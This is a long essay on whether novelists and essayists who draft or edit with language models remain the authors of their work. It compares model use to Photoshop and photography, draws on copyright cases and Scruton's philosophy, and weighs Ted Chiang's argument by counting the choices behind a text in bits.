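# Whether writers can use language models to draft and edit and still be the authors

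## What it means to be the author of a text written with a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a user's input. Novelists, poets and essayists now use these programs for jobs as small as fixing commas and as large as writing a whole book. They disagree about whether a person who uses a model in these ways is still the text's author.

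Christopher Sorrentino, an American writer with seven published books, described one such case in *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (The Yale Review, June 2026; "LLM" means large language model). He gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an idea for a story in which perhaps eight people enter a room for a holiday meal and the narrator shows each of them choosing a seat. GPT-4 returned a draft of about four hundred words, with an overheated dining room, a family reunion and several quarrels. Sorrentino asked for versions in other styles, then for barer and barer ones, until he had about twenty. He kept eight, revised them line by line and arranged them from the most elaborate to the simplest. The result is the story "Almost Infinite".

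Sorrentino wondered whether he was abdicating responsibility when he let the model generate most of a draft. He decided that working this way had made authorship possible for him again, "in a sense meaningful to me". That qualification matters because "author" has several senses, and someone who writes with a model can be the author in one sense but not in another.

### How a language model produces text

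At each step, the model uses the text so far to give a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In its simplified example, only four words can follow: "all" (44%), "the" (33%), "your" (15%) and "that" (8%). The program picks one, adds it to the phrase and repeats the process with the longer text, thousands of times for a chapter.

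If the program always picked the most probable word, it would return the same text whenever it received the same input, but the prose would be generic and often repetitive. Most systems instead draw the next word at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. In the example, "the" comes up about one time in three, and the text after it then differs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable words. The program divides the model's raw score for each word by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 59% and 0.1 raises it to 95%, while 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. At low temperatures the answers barely vary. In the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), three low-temperature replies to a request for an unconventional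 cat's name all proposed some form of "Sir Whiskerflame".

Two writers who type the same prompt (the instructions and material a user gives the model) will usually get different chapters, and so will one writer who types it twice. The prompt narrows the range of texts the model might produce but doesn't determine which one it produces. Sorrentino compares the process to spinning a wheel and deciding whether to keep the result or spin again.

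Chatbots work the same way. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, ask the reader to imagine a film script in which a person talks to an AI assistant, with the assistant's reply torn off. The model fills in the missing part a word at a time. Anything the writer has pasted in, such as three finished chapters, is also part of the script, so the model can continue the story with the right characters and roughly the right tone.

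Even so, a language model can settle where a line is heading as well as its next word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an example. Researchers examined one model's internal state while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the internal state already represented the word "rabbit", and the line then led up to it. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. This makes it harder to say that the person designed the whole text and the model only typed it.

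The probabilities come from training. A program has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Most of the text comes from the web, and developers add collections of books, many of them under copyright. Developers then train the model further on example instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people have ranked, to make it an assistant that follows requests.

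From a novel, a model mostly learns which words, scenes and turns of plot usually follow which. Models also memorize some of their training text, though. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that the first few words of a *Harry Potter* book were enough to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. More often, models reproduce patterns that are common in their training text. Longreads, introducing a magazine feature on novelists who use AI, mentions Jennifer Lepp, who writes mysteries set in a magical version of Florida. Her setting has hardly any swords, but her writing program kept giving them to the characters, presumably because so much other fantasy has them.

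### The stages of a book and the five uses

A book usually starts from a premise, which states the idea in a sentence or two. An outline then sets the order of events or arguments, and a draft turns the outline into prose. The writer changes structure, scenes and characters in revision, reworks sentences in the line edit, and corrects the remaining errors in proofreading. Few writers go through these stages strictly in order. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) summarises the classic psychological account, by Flower and Hayes in 1981, in which writers move back and forth between planning, putting plans into language and reviewing the result.

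A model can take part at any of these stages, and the person need not be in charge. *CoWriter* (2026) presents a system for writing documents with a model, covering almost the same stages, from brainstorming to copyediting and outside review. Under its instructions, the model leads while the user steers and checks.

Five uses cover most of what writers do:

1. Proofreading. The writer finishes the text, and the model corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation.
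2. Feedback and ideas, with no model text kept. The model comments on a draft, answers research questions or suggests plot turns, and the writer writes every sentence.
3. Rewriting the author's own passages. The writer supplies a paragraph or a chapter and asks for a tighter, clearer or differently pitched version.
4. Drafting from the author's detailed outline, then revising. The writer decides what happens and in what order, the model produces the prose, and the writer reworks it.
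5. Drafting from a short premise with light edits. The writer supplies an idea, and the model produces both the plan and the prose.

A novelist can move from rewriting to drafting with a model in one afternoon, in the same chat. Asking the model to tighten a chapter she has written is rewriting. Asking for the next chapter and supplying two pages of scene-by-scene notes is drafting from an outline. Typing only "now write chapter two, where they find the body" is drafting from a premise.

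Real writers fall at different points along this range. For *From Pen to Prompt* (2025), Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interviewed 18 creative writers who already worked with AI and watched them do it. One essayist used ChatGPT for research and to explore themes but refused to keep any of its text, saying there was no proper way to credit it. Several novelists generated whole scenes or chapters. Some of them used Novelcrafter, a program in which the writer types a summary of a scene, clicks "Generate Prose" and edits the result.

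There are many degrees between giving a model a premise and giving it an outline. To build test material for detecting AI ideas in long texts, *IdeaLens* (2026) uses requests at five levels of detail. The barest names only a type of document and a subject. The next adds genre, audience and tone, later levels add themes and then structure, and the last gives a full outline. It can be hard to tell from outside how much a writer supplied. Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist, has produced about 370 books since February 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and says she can draft a whole book "in one sequence", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*. A book every 1.75 days leaves little time for revision, which puts her near the premise end, but how near depends on how much she plans before the model starts.

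The five uses also don't capture everything. "Almost Infinite" began with a short premise, but picking eight versions out of twenty and reworking each line is more than "light edits". Sorrentino's "Housewife Studies" is about twenty pages long, while the transcript of his exchanges with GPT-2, an older model, is more than eighty. The model introduced a man named Lance, whom Sorrentino had never thought of, and Sorrentino developed him into an absent figure who affects at least four other characters.

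### Four senses of "author"

People who argue about whether Sorrentino or Hart is an author may mean different things by "author." They may mean the person whose choices make the text what it is (creative authorship), the person who owns the copyright, or the person who has to answer for any libel or error in the text. Or they may mean the person who feels that the text is theirs, a feeling researchers call psychological ownership.

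Ghostwriting separated creative authorship, copyright, accountability and the feeling of ownership long before language models did. Suppose a retired footballer hires a ghostwriter for a memoir. The ghostwriter decides which match to open with, what to leave out and how to word nearly every sentence, and so has the better claim to creative authorship, at least for how the story is told. The contract gives the footballer the copyright. If a former manager objects to something in the book, reporters ask the footballer to answer for it. The footballer may also feel that the book is entirely theirs because it is about their life.

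Each sense can also come loose by itself:

- Creative choices: a ghostwriter can shape a whole book and have no right to sell a copy of it.
- Legal ownership: a novelist's daughter who inherits the copyright owns the novels without having written a word of them.
- Answerability: in *LongWriter-Zero*, a machine-learning paper from 2025, the researchers disclose that language models polished their wording, and they take sole responsibility for the content all the same.
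- Felt ownership: Lepp, who publishes as Leanne Leeds, told The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers, that she had let the program Sudowrite generate most of a novel's opening chapters. She liked the text and disliked how she felt about it, and she stopped using the program that way.

Unlike a human ghostwriter, a language model cannot claim part of a book as its own, ask for a credit or take any of the blame. One of the writers Guo and colleagues interviewed, a fantasy novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome, had thought about hiring a ghostwriter or co-author but turned to AI instead. The novelist put the program's share of the work at 30 to 35%. Either the choices the program made count as the novelist's, because the novelist ran it and approved the result, or that part of the book has no creative author. Much of the disagreement among writers is about which of these is right.

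### Three positions

Some writers hold that a model is a tool, as Photoshop is for photographers, and that whoever directs it and decides what to keep is the author. Stephen Marche, who made the novella *Death of an Author* with ChatGPT and other programs, took this view when he described Sudowrite to The Creative Penn (2023) as a "stochastic writing instrument", one whose output depends partly on chance. Others, most famously the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, hold that writing consists of choosing the words, so a writer who leaves the sentences to a model gives up authorship too. A third view is that authorship depends on how the work is divided, so the same person can be the author of one chapter and not of the next.

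All three can agree that Sorrentino is the author of the lines he rewrote. They disagree about whether he is also the author of GPT-4's first four hundred words, and of whatever remains of them in the finished story.

Defenders of the tool view and their opponents disagree most sharply about control of the wording. Because a prompt leaves the words to the model and to chance, defenders have to argue that the writer exercises control by selecting and revising. Opponents can reply that an editor also selects and revises, and nobody calls the editor the author. Copyright law has had to make a similar distinction.

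They also differ over what the model does to content and voice. A writer who accepts the swords, or Lance, has taken in something from outside. Whether that is more like a painter using a lucky drip or a student copying a neighbour's answer depends partly on how strongly the model influences writers and whether they notice.

Writers' own sense of ownership is also some evidence of authorship, though it can mislead in either direction. Some writers who tried the AI co-writer described in *Fabula* (2026) felt that the text was theirs because they had edited it so heavily, while others felt that it lacked an authorial voice.

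Another part of authorship is acceptance by readers, publishers and prize juries, who decide in practice whom to treat as an author. In November 2026 Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. The next day he acknowledged that ChatGPT had written one sentence of the winning novel, according to Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026); RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026) reports that it was half a sentence. Jaenada kept the prize, but Thélyson Orélien, whose novel had been among the season's favourites, had already lost his place on the Goncourt list after accusations that he had used AI.

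## The case that a language model is a tool, as Photoshop is for photographers

Paul Bock, an engineer who also exhibits photographs, calls Photoshop "a word processor for images" in an essay for Luminous Landscape, a photography site. People who mutter that a picture was photoshopped, Bock notes, never ask whether a novelist used a word processor. Bock puts AI in the same family, "no different in principle" from the typewriter or the printing press. Many writers who use language models reason the same way. Written out, the argument runs:

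1. A photographer who edits a picture in Photoshop is still its author.
2. A language model is like Photoshop in the respects that matter for authorship.
3. So a writer who uses a language model is still the author of the text.

Hardly anyone now disputes that photographers who use Photoshop still author their photographs, so the argument depends mostly on whether a language model is like Photoshop. Stephen Marche asserts that it is in Dropbox's *Author Stephen Marche on how to create with AI* (2023), where he calls a model "a creative tool like Photoshop or CGI". He adds that it has no original mind and is good at producing the standard form of something, which leaves the originality to the person. Bock supports the comparison by arguing that results depend on the user. Someone without talent won't produce great literature with a word processor, and Bock thinks the same is true of AI.

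Skill in using a model shows that the writer contributes something, but it doesn't prove authorship. A client who briefs an architect well gets a better house than one who briefs badly, but still isn't the architect. Whether a writer's contribution amounts to authorship depends on what it is, and Marche has described his in unusual detail.

### How Marche made "Death of an Author"

In January 2023 Jacob Weisberg, the chief executive of Pushkin Industries, asked Marche for a short novel of about 25,000 words, 95% of it computer-generated. Marche explains in *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (2023) that he worked out the plot away from any computer, on a long skate with his daughter and a walk with his son, and took many notes. Then he gave ChatGPT narrow instructions, such as asking it to report the murder of a writer called Peggy Firmin in the style of the Toronto Star. He pasted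 the results into Sudowrite and told it to make almost every passage more active or more conversational.

He wanted the book to read like Raymond Chandler, but asking for Chandler by name produced a cheesy imitation. He did better when he asked ChatGPT to write about the murder as a Chinese nature poet might, then used Sudowrite to make the passage livelier, chattier and finally more like Hemingway. He used a third system, Cohere, for similes. He gave it descriptions of the smell of coffee and kept refreshing until he got a simile he liked: "The smell of coffee was like fog burning off a field."

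Marche credits the book's quality to an elaborate plan, long familiarity with the programs and, above all, knowing what a finished paragraph looks like. He compares himself to a hip-hop producer, who has to know the whole history of beats but doesn't need to be able to play the drums.

Of the five uses, this is closest to drafting from a detailed outline, except that Marche had a program do much of the revising too. He first wanted to publish under his own name, because people credit a photograph to the photographer and not to the Hasselblad camera. He then decided that the comparison was imprecise. To say that Stephen Marche wrote the book "would be inaccurate as a matter of fact", because a machine wrote it on his instructions, though he is its author "legally". Marche is one of the best-known defenders of the tool view, yet he claims only the plan, the taste and legal authorship, and doesn't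 claim to have written the sentences. The book came out under the name Aidan Marchine, which ChatGPT had suggested.

He also told Dropbox that in 20 or 30 places the program produced something he would never have created, such as a woman on a dock who turns out to be wearing a yellow dress. Photographers also find things in their pictures that they didn't expect, but those things were in front of the lens.

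In *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age*, published in the MIT Press Reader, Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a bolder claim. He proposes that prompting may become an artistic medium in its own right, as photography did. A request for a poem about sadness gets drivel, he writes, and it takes skill and patience to find a prompt that does better. This claim differs from the one about Photoshop. If prompting is a new art, the person who prompts is an artist in that medium, but may or may not be the author of the sentences the model returns.

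Oppenheimer wrote the essay with AI, which found quotations, suggested examples and proposed prose that he edited and kept. He thinks sorting out who wrote which part would be as pointless as debating whether a spellchecker deserves credit. Yet unlike a spellchecker, the AI supplied knowledge he lacked. He says he couldn't have written the essay without AI because he doesn't know enough art history.

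### How photographers came to count as authors

Defenders of the tool view rely heavily on the history of photography, because critics once complained about cameras, as they now do about language models, that a machine did the work. In 1839 the painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared painting dead after seeing a daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph on a metal plate. By the late 1850s the poet and critic Charles Baudelaire was calling the photographic industry art's "most mortal enemy" (Fortune, 2023).

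American courts had to answer that complaint in a dispute over a portrait of Oscar Wilde. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, took the picture in 1882, and a lithographic company sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies without permission. The company argued that the Constitution lets Congress grant copyright only to authors, and that a photograph has no author because it merely reproduces whatever was in front of the camera.

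In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde because of what he did before he exposed the plate. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The photograph therefore gave visible form to his "own original mental conception". On ordinary photographs, taken without such preparation, the justices wrote, "we decide nothing". Later American courts protected nearly all photographs, but the reasoning in this case rests on Sarony's arrangements, not on his use of the camera.

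That gives some support to a novelist who plans every scene. The opinion also relies on an English case from 1883, *Nottage v. Jackson*, which is a problem for a writer who plans less. The owners of a London photographic business arranged with the captain of the Australian cricketers to photograph the team, and sent an employee out of town to do it. They later sued over copies, claiming to be the photograph's authors, and lost. One of the judges, Brett, wrote that the author was "the man who is the effective cause" of the picture, the one who had put the players in position.

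The owners in the cricket case had chosen the subject and ordered the picture. A writer who types "now write chapter two, where they find the body" has done about as much, and the US Copyright Office takes a similar view of prompts. The law could treat the employee as the author in the cricket case, but there is no such employee when a model writes the chapter.

Photographers also make choices in the darkroom, after the exposure. They dodge parts of a print, shading them from the enlarger's light to make them lighter, and burn other parts, giving them extra light to make them darker. Ansel Adams, the American landscape photographer, spent many hours on this and compared the negative to a composer's score and the print to its performance. Adams made both the negative and the print, so his comparison fits a novelist who revises her own draft. A novelist who revises a model's draft is like a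 musician performing a score she didn't compose. Nobody considers that musician the composer, though she gets credit for the performance, which sometimes matters more than the score.

Photoshop made the darkroom's methods faster and opened them to anyone with a computer, and the argument started again. Bock recalls that contests first excluded digital photographs, then grudgingly allowed Photoshop for cropping and minor changes of tone. World Press Photo, the Amsterdam-based photojournalism contest, introduced its first rule on manipulation in 2009, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. In 2014 it began asking photographers who reached the late rounds for their original camera files. So photographers accepted Photoshop, but contests put conditions on its use.

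### Scruton's argument that the camera shuts out the photographer's thought

The English philosopher Roger Scruton thought that the nineteenth-century doubters had a point. In *Photography and Representation*, Scruton (1981) argues that a painting of a man need not correspond to any actual man, because the painter's intention determines what it shows. A photograph of a man is caused by a particular man, who must have existed and looked roughly like that when it was taken. Scruton concludes that the painting expresses a thought about its subject, while the photograph records how something looked. He is describing an "ideal" photograph, a logical fiction that isolates what is special about the medium, and he grants that real photographers also use the methods of painting.

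Scruton answers the objection that photographers choose the subject, the angle and the light by saying that a person can do as much with an empty frame. Someone could place the frame in front of a street so that it cuts off an ugly tower and centers a pretty lane, but what they see through it is still the street. He thinks posing the subject makes no difference either, because a photographer who drapes a model as Venus has created the representation of Venus in the studio, and the camera only copies it. By this reasoning, Sarony's art was in what he did in the room before he took the picture. The Supreme Court found it there too, but Scruton would deny that the photograph itself contains that art.

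The last step in Scruton's argument concerns detail. A viewer can ask why any feature of a painting is there and hope for an answer about the painter's purposes. A photographer has no such answer for the dust on a sleeve or the wrinkles on a hand. He can paint them out, but then, Scruton writes, "he has now become a painter". Scruton quotes a 1904 notebook entry in which James Joyce denied that photographs are works of art, because a photograph is "not a human disposition of sensible matter".

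If Scruton is right, editing makes a photographer an author only to the extent that it turns the photograph into something like a painting. The tool argument would then fail at its first step. Most philosophers who have responded to him think he is wrong, but they disagree about where his argument goes wrong. Some accept his account of the mechanism but reply that what matters is how a photographer uses it. Others argue that a photograph isn't finished when the shutter closes, because someone still has to make choices in turning the trace left by the light into a picture.

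In *Arrangement and Timing*, Cavedon-Taylor calls this difficulty the Problem of the Missing Agent. If the world supplies a photograph's content, the photographer seems to have no part in causing it. Cavedon-Taylor responds with a distinction the philosopher Fred Dretske drew between triggering and structuring causes. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ring, but the electrician who wired the button to the bell is also a cause, which Dretske called a structuring cause, because her wiring is why pressing the button rings the bell. A photographer can likewise be a cause of the picture by arranging the conditions under which light produces it.

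Someone who rejects Scruton's argument about cameras can't accept all of it for language models, because the part about subjects doesn't apply to them. A photograph can't show a dinner that never took place, but GPT-4 described one for Sorrentino, and no actual dining room caused the description.

The point about detail also applies to language models. Marche can say why he kept the yellow dress on the woman on the dock, but not why it was in the draft. Ted Chiang makes a related argument about the number of choices a writer makes. But photographers don't choose every wrinkle either, so anyone who says that a machine's role in the details rules out authorship must say the same of photographers.

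The comparison with photography doesn't give every user of a model the photographer's credit. The replies to Scruton all depend on things that photographers do, such as arranging, timing and printing. Some uses of a model involve comparable work, but others involve hardly any. Marche's chain of instructions could fairly be called a structuring cause, while typing a premise and accepting the output is much closer to pressing the doorbell.

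Another difference is that the unchosen details in a photograph come from a scene the photographer found and stood in front of, while those in a model's draft come from patterns in other people's writing. The model's details also arrive already in sentences, which are what a writer is supposed to make. A defender can answer that novelists have always used found language, including overheard remarks and lines from newspapers. That is a good answer for an occasional borrowed line, but a weaker one for 95% of a book.

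### What Photoshop changes and what a model supplies

For most of Photoshop's history, photographers used it to alter pictures they had taken. It now also has a feature called Generative Fill, which lets users select part of an image and describe what they want an AI model to add. TechRadar published the photographer Ben Brain's pictures of real streets, to each of which he had added a dancing flamingo with the feature. Brain decided to include a flamingo and where to put it, but he didn't photograph or draw it.

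The argument combines agreement about Photoshop's older tools with a likeness to its newer ones. Almost everyone agrees that a photographer who tones, crops and retouches a picture remains its author, but a model that drafts chapters does something quite different. Generative Fill is much closer to what such a model does, but photographers do not agree that someone who uses it has authored the whole picture.

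Contest rules show which edits photographers accept, though organizers don't all set their limits for the same reason. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, for its 2026 contest, permits cropping and moderate color adjustments. It forbids adding, removing or rearranging people or objects, even a shadow or a mark on someone's skin, and disqualifies any entry that uses generative fill. In November 2023, after several days of criticism, World Press Photo dropped its plan to admit AI-generated images to its experimental Open Format category, according to its *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*. The 2027 contest still bans them.

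Those rules exist so that viewers can trust a news photograph to show how the scene looked. World Press Photo also forbids montages, even if the photographer took every picture used in them. Novelists don't promise that their scenes took place, so such rules have little relevance to them.

Camera clubs care about whose work a picture is. The Australian Photographic Society's *National Image Conditions* (2023) require entrants to be the author of the image "and all parts thereof". They may combine boats, buildings and people from a dozen photographs, or swap in a new sky, if they took every picture themselves. They may remove a tree and cover the gap with material from the same photograph. They may not use a program to generate a waterfall, or snow that turns summer into winter. The Photographic Alliance of Great Britain explains in *'Artificial Intelligence' in Photography* that what people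 do for their own use is up to them, but competitors need assurance that the others are entering only their own original work.

Bock objects to all of this. He argues that judges may mark a picture down but shouldn't tell artists which tools to use, and he points out that nobody told Jackson Pollock he couldn't drip paint. He has a point about art in general, and a contest's rules can't settle who is an author. But the rules are still good evidence of what photographers regard as their own work, and the tool argument relies on photographers' example.

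### The analogy applied to the five uses

Proofreading is the easy case. Correcting commas in a finished chapter is like removing dust from a scan, which even World Press Photo allows.

A writer who takes a model's feedback but keeps none of its text is nearly as easy a case. A friend who suggests cropping a print tighter has no claim on the picture, and a contest that searched the file for generated material would find none. The comparison with photography is less useful for ideas. If a model proposes the twist that a whole novel depends on, the writer has accepted a bigger contribution than a suggested crop, and photography has no close equivalent.

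When a language model only cuts and reorders an author's words, the rewrite resembles a photo repair made from the photograph's own pixels. A rewrite that puts the author's points into new words is more like AI enlargement, which keeps the composition but invents fine detail to fill the larger image. Photographers disagree about whether that is acceptable. World Press Photo bans Adobe's enlarging tool, Super Resolution, because it introduces new information, while the Canadian Association for Photographic Art's *AI Summary* lists the same tool as safe.

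The Photographic Society of South Africa's *Photography Statement and FAQ* (2025) allows generative tools in Lightroom, a sister program of Photoshop, when the user gives no prompt, on the theory that the fill then generally comes from surrounding pixels, while a prompt may bring in "foreign" ones. That theory is weak, because a generative model invents pixels either way, and the Canadian association bans generative fill with or without a prompt.

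Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026), a letter from the magazine's editor, is also a borderline case. The editor talked through some ideas, and an AI program transcribed them and assembled the letter. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," the letter says. A photographer who supplied the idea and left the form to a program would have trouble entering the result in most of these contests.

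If a writer has a model draft from her detailed outline, she fails the Australian rule for photographs, because she didn't make all the parts. She has a better case under the Supreme Court's reasoning, since she decided who is in the scene, what they want and how it ends, much as Sarony arranged Wilde and the draperies. But Sarony could see Wilde before he exposed the plate, and the camera recorded what he had arranged, whereas a chapter outline leaves open most of what a reader will read. This gap matters less the more she rewrites, and by the end she may have replaced the model's wording altogether, as Scruton's retoucher paints over the photograph.

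Having a model draft from a short premise and then editing lightly is like typing a description and receiving a finished image, which the old Photoshop could not do. Boris Eldagsen, the artist best known for making images this way, rejects the comparison with photography. In 2023 he won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an image of two women, then revealed that he had made it with AI and refused the prize. He takes his prompted images seriously as work and teaches others to make them, but in Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* he says that "promptography is not photography". A novelist could likewise distinguish prompting from writing and still be proud of the prompted work.

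A photographer using Photoshop can go from editing a photo to generating part of it without noticing. The Remove tool's generative AI setting can be on, off or "Auto", which lets the program choose. CAPA's *Photoshop AI Pitfalls* (2025) warns entrants that "Auto" may add generated content and tells them to check the setting before they start. A writer who asks a chatbot to smooth a paragraph runs a similar risk, because the chatbot may add a new image or claim while fixing the grammar.

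### What happened to the portrait painters

Oppenheimer and Marche are both encouraged that painting survived the camera. Oppenheimer credits photography with freeing painters for Impressionism, Cubism and Surrealism. Marche told Dropbox that once a machine could reproduce a face, the ability to paint a likeness suddenly lost its value, but the ability to make an interesting painting did not. He hopes original thinking will gain value in the same way, and he doesn't expect AI to replace anyone.

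His own example supports the opposite conclusion for painters who made their living from portraits. Before the 1840s, a family that wanted a small portrait to keep in a locket or send abroad paid a painter of miniatures. Within a generation, most such families went to a photographer, who was quicker and far cheaper. Some miniaturists bought cameras and others found work tinting photographs by hand, but most of the people who gained recognition as photographers were not the painters who had lost commissions. The court ruling that Sarony was an author did not help a miniaturist who had no sitters. Similarly, a novelist could clearly be the author of a book she drafted with a model and still find that readers have plenty of other books to choose from.

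## The case that a writer who hands over the sentences hands over authorship

Marche claimed the plan and the taste behind *Death of an Author*, but not the sentences. Ted Chiang thinks most of the writing happens in the sentences. In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" (The New Yorker, August 2024), he describes art as the result of many choices. A fiction writer chooses nearly every word, consciously or not, so a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred. Guo and colleagues open their study of writers who use AI with this passage, and Oliver (2024) quotes it in full in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* to reject it.

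In a passage quoted in Boucher's *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, Chiang accepts photography as an art. He suspects it didn't look like one at first because setting up a camera and starting the exposure didn't seem to involve many choices. People later realized how many choices a photographer makes, even if those choices are hard to name. He doubts that the same will happen with image generators, because a painter makes far more choices than would fit into a prompt of a few hundred words.

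Chiang raises an apparent counterexample, the film director Bennett Miller. Miller wrote detailed prompts for DALL-E 2, an image generator, repeatedly asked for revisions, and produced more than 100,000 pictures to get the twenty he showed at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang compares this to hacking Microsoft Paint until it behaves like Photoshop. He thinks AI companies want to sell the opposite, a lot of output for a little effort. He also imagines a program that needs 100,000 words of prompts to produce a novel made of a different 100,000 words, and grants that its user might deserve to be called the novel's author. He objects to how little most users put in compared with what they get out.

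In an interview with Erickson (2025) in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang argued that Photoshop gives its users control over a great many of the ways an image can vary. The controls are also predictable, so a practiced user knows what each one will do. A short prompt offers neither that range of control nor that predictability. If Chiang is right, the tool argument's best example counts against it, because Photoshop's users earn their credit by making the many choices the program leaves to them.

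### Counting the choices

Chiang admits that counting one choice per word oversimplifies. A writer who has typed "salt and" is hardly choosing when she adds "pepper", but she has many options when she names the murderer. Information theory accounts for this difference by measuring choices in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so it takes two bits to pick one option from four and ten to pick one from 1,024. The less predictable a word is, the more bits it takes to specify.

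This illustrative calculation uses assumed round numbers. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each one there were about four equally plausible options, a choice of 2 bits. Specifying the whole novel then takes 200,000 bits. A prompt of 300 tokens, at a generous 10 bits each, supplies 3,000 of them, or 1.5%. The program's random draws supply nearly all the rest.

A writer who generates 16 complete drafts and keeps the best has little control over the text. Four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one draft from 16, so the choice adds at most 4 bits of information. A formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) limits the effect of such a selection further, to about 2.6 bits.

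A writer adds far more information by selecting smaller pieces of text. If the novel has 5,000 sentences of 20 tokens each, choosing the best of 16 versions of every sentence adds 20,000 bits. Marche did something like this when he kept refreshing Cohere for a simile. Rewriting can add even more, because the writer chooses every replacement token herself, and each is worth 2 bits on the same assumption.

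| What the writer does after typing the 300-token prompt | Bits supplied | Share of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Picks the best of 16 whole drafts | 3,004 | 1.5% |
| Replaces 2% of the tokens in a light edit | 7,000 | 3.5% |
| Picks the best of 16 versions of every sentence | 23,000 | 11.5% |
| Rewrites half the tokens | 103,000 | 51.5% |

The last figure slightly overstates the writer's contribution, since her rewriting removes some of what the prompt had determined. A detailed outline also changes the result, since one of 10,000 tokens supplies 10% of the novel's information if its words are as informative as the novel's.

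Measured values fall on both sides of 2 bits per token. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had a language model predict 925 human-written stories from Reddit and found an average of about 3.7 bits per token. At that rate the prompt's share of the novel drops to 0.8%. Fiction written by models is more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many options a model effectively has for each next token as it writes a story. For one model, training to follow instructions reduced the number from about four (2 bits) to 2.17 (1.1 bits). At 1.1 bits the prompt's share rises to 2.7%, but only because the rest of the text involves less choice. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found poems harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia.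 A poet who accepts a generated line therefore probably gives up more choice per word than an essayist does.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned the same idea into a measurement. They calculate how surprising a finished text is to a model that lacks the user's input, and how surprising it is once the model has that input. The human share is the drop in surprise as a fraction of the original:

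human share = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Here x is the input, y is the text, and I(y) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text without the input. I(y | x) is the same quantity given the input. Among real exchanges with ChatGPT, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative-writing request scored 16.14%. Human annotators agreed with the measure on which text had more human contribution in 96% of 1,500 pairs, but the researchers had used only pairs with clearly different scores. A prompt also counts for more in the score of a short text than in that of a novel. Xie and colleagues warn that information is not the same as creativity and that their score does not determine authorship.

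### What the count leaves out

In a sum like this, a bit that specifies a comma counts as much as a bit that specifies the murderer. "The narrator turns out to be the killer" takes about ten tokens, or at most 100 bits, yet it changes how a reader understands every chapter. Zhong and colleagues picture a story as a tree, with the main idea at the top, a handful of parts below it, smaller parts below those, and single words at the bottom. Most of the branches, and so most of the bits, are near the bottom, but a decision near the top limits everything below it. Early choices also have a lasting influence. Scheibner and colleagues found that in web text, earlier text helped predict the next character over stretches of about 10,000 characters.

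This is a good reason not to read 1.5% as the writer's share of the credit, but it doesn't make the person who supplies the plot the author of the prose. Agatha Christie's brother-in-law suggested to her that the narrator of a detective story could be the murderer. She used the idea in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, and nobody thinks he wrote the novel. Chiang's explanation, in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), is that a writer's medium is sentences.

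Photographs are a stronger objection to counting bits. A ten-megabyte picture file holds 80 million bits. If the photographer's decisions about place, moment, lens and light came to 3,000 bits, she would have supplied less than 0.004% of the file, a far smaller share than the novelist supplied with the prompt. So a low percentage can't rule out authorship by itself. Chiang's point about predictability partly answers this objection, because a photographer knows what a longer exposure will do, while a prompter can't predict what the model will write. But a street photographer can't predict the passers-by either.

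Several critics think Chiang has miscounted. Boucher, who makes work with AI, argues that a prompt corresponds to a single brush stroke and that the work consists of all the prompts and outputs together. Oliver likewise objects that writers can prompt again and again. The writers Guo and colleagues observed did work this way, making decisions at many points over many rounds. The study shows that a committed user can make many choices, but the researchers didn't count them or compare them with the choices in an unaided draft. Miller's selection of twenty pictures from 100,000 amounts to only about 271 bits, fewer than a 30-token prompt contains at the generous rate, but this simple count leaves out everything he learned from looking at the pictures and changing his requests.

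Others deny that art needs many choices. Matteo Wong, in an Atlantic article that Boucher quotes in another post, points to a Dada collage made by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, and to writers such as Samuel Beckett who used chance to compose texts. Damiani, in *What Ted Chiang's New Yorker Essay Gets Wrong About Art and AI*, adds Duchamp's readymades, ordinary objects that became art because he chose them. These examples weaken Chiang's definition of art more than his view of authorship. Duchamp was the artist of *Fountain* even though he hadn't designed the urinal, and Oppenheimer's prompt artists may likewise be artists without having written their sentences.

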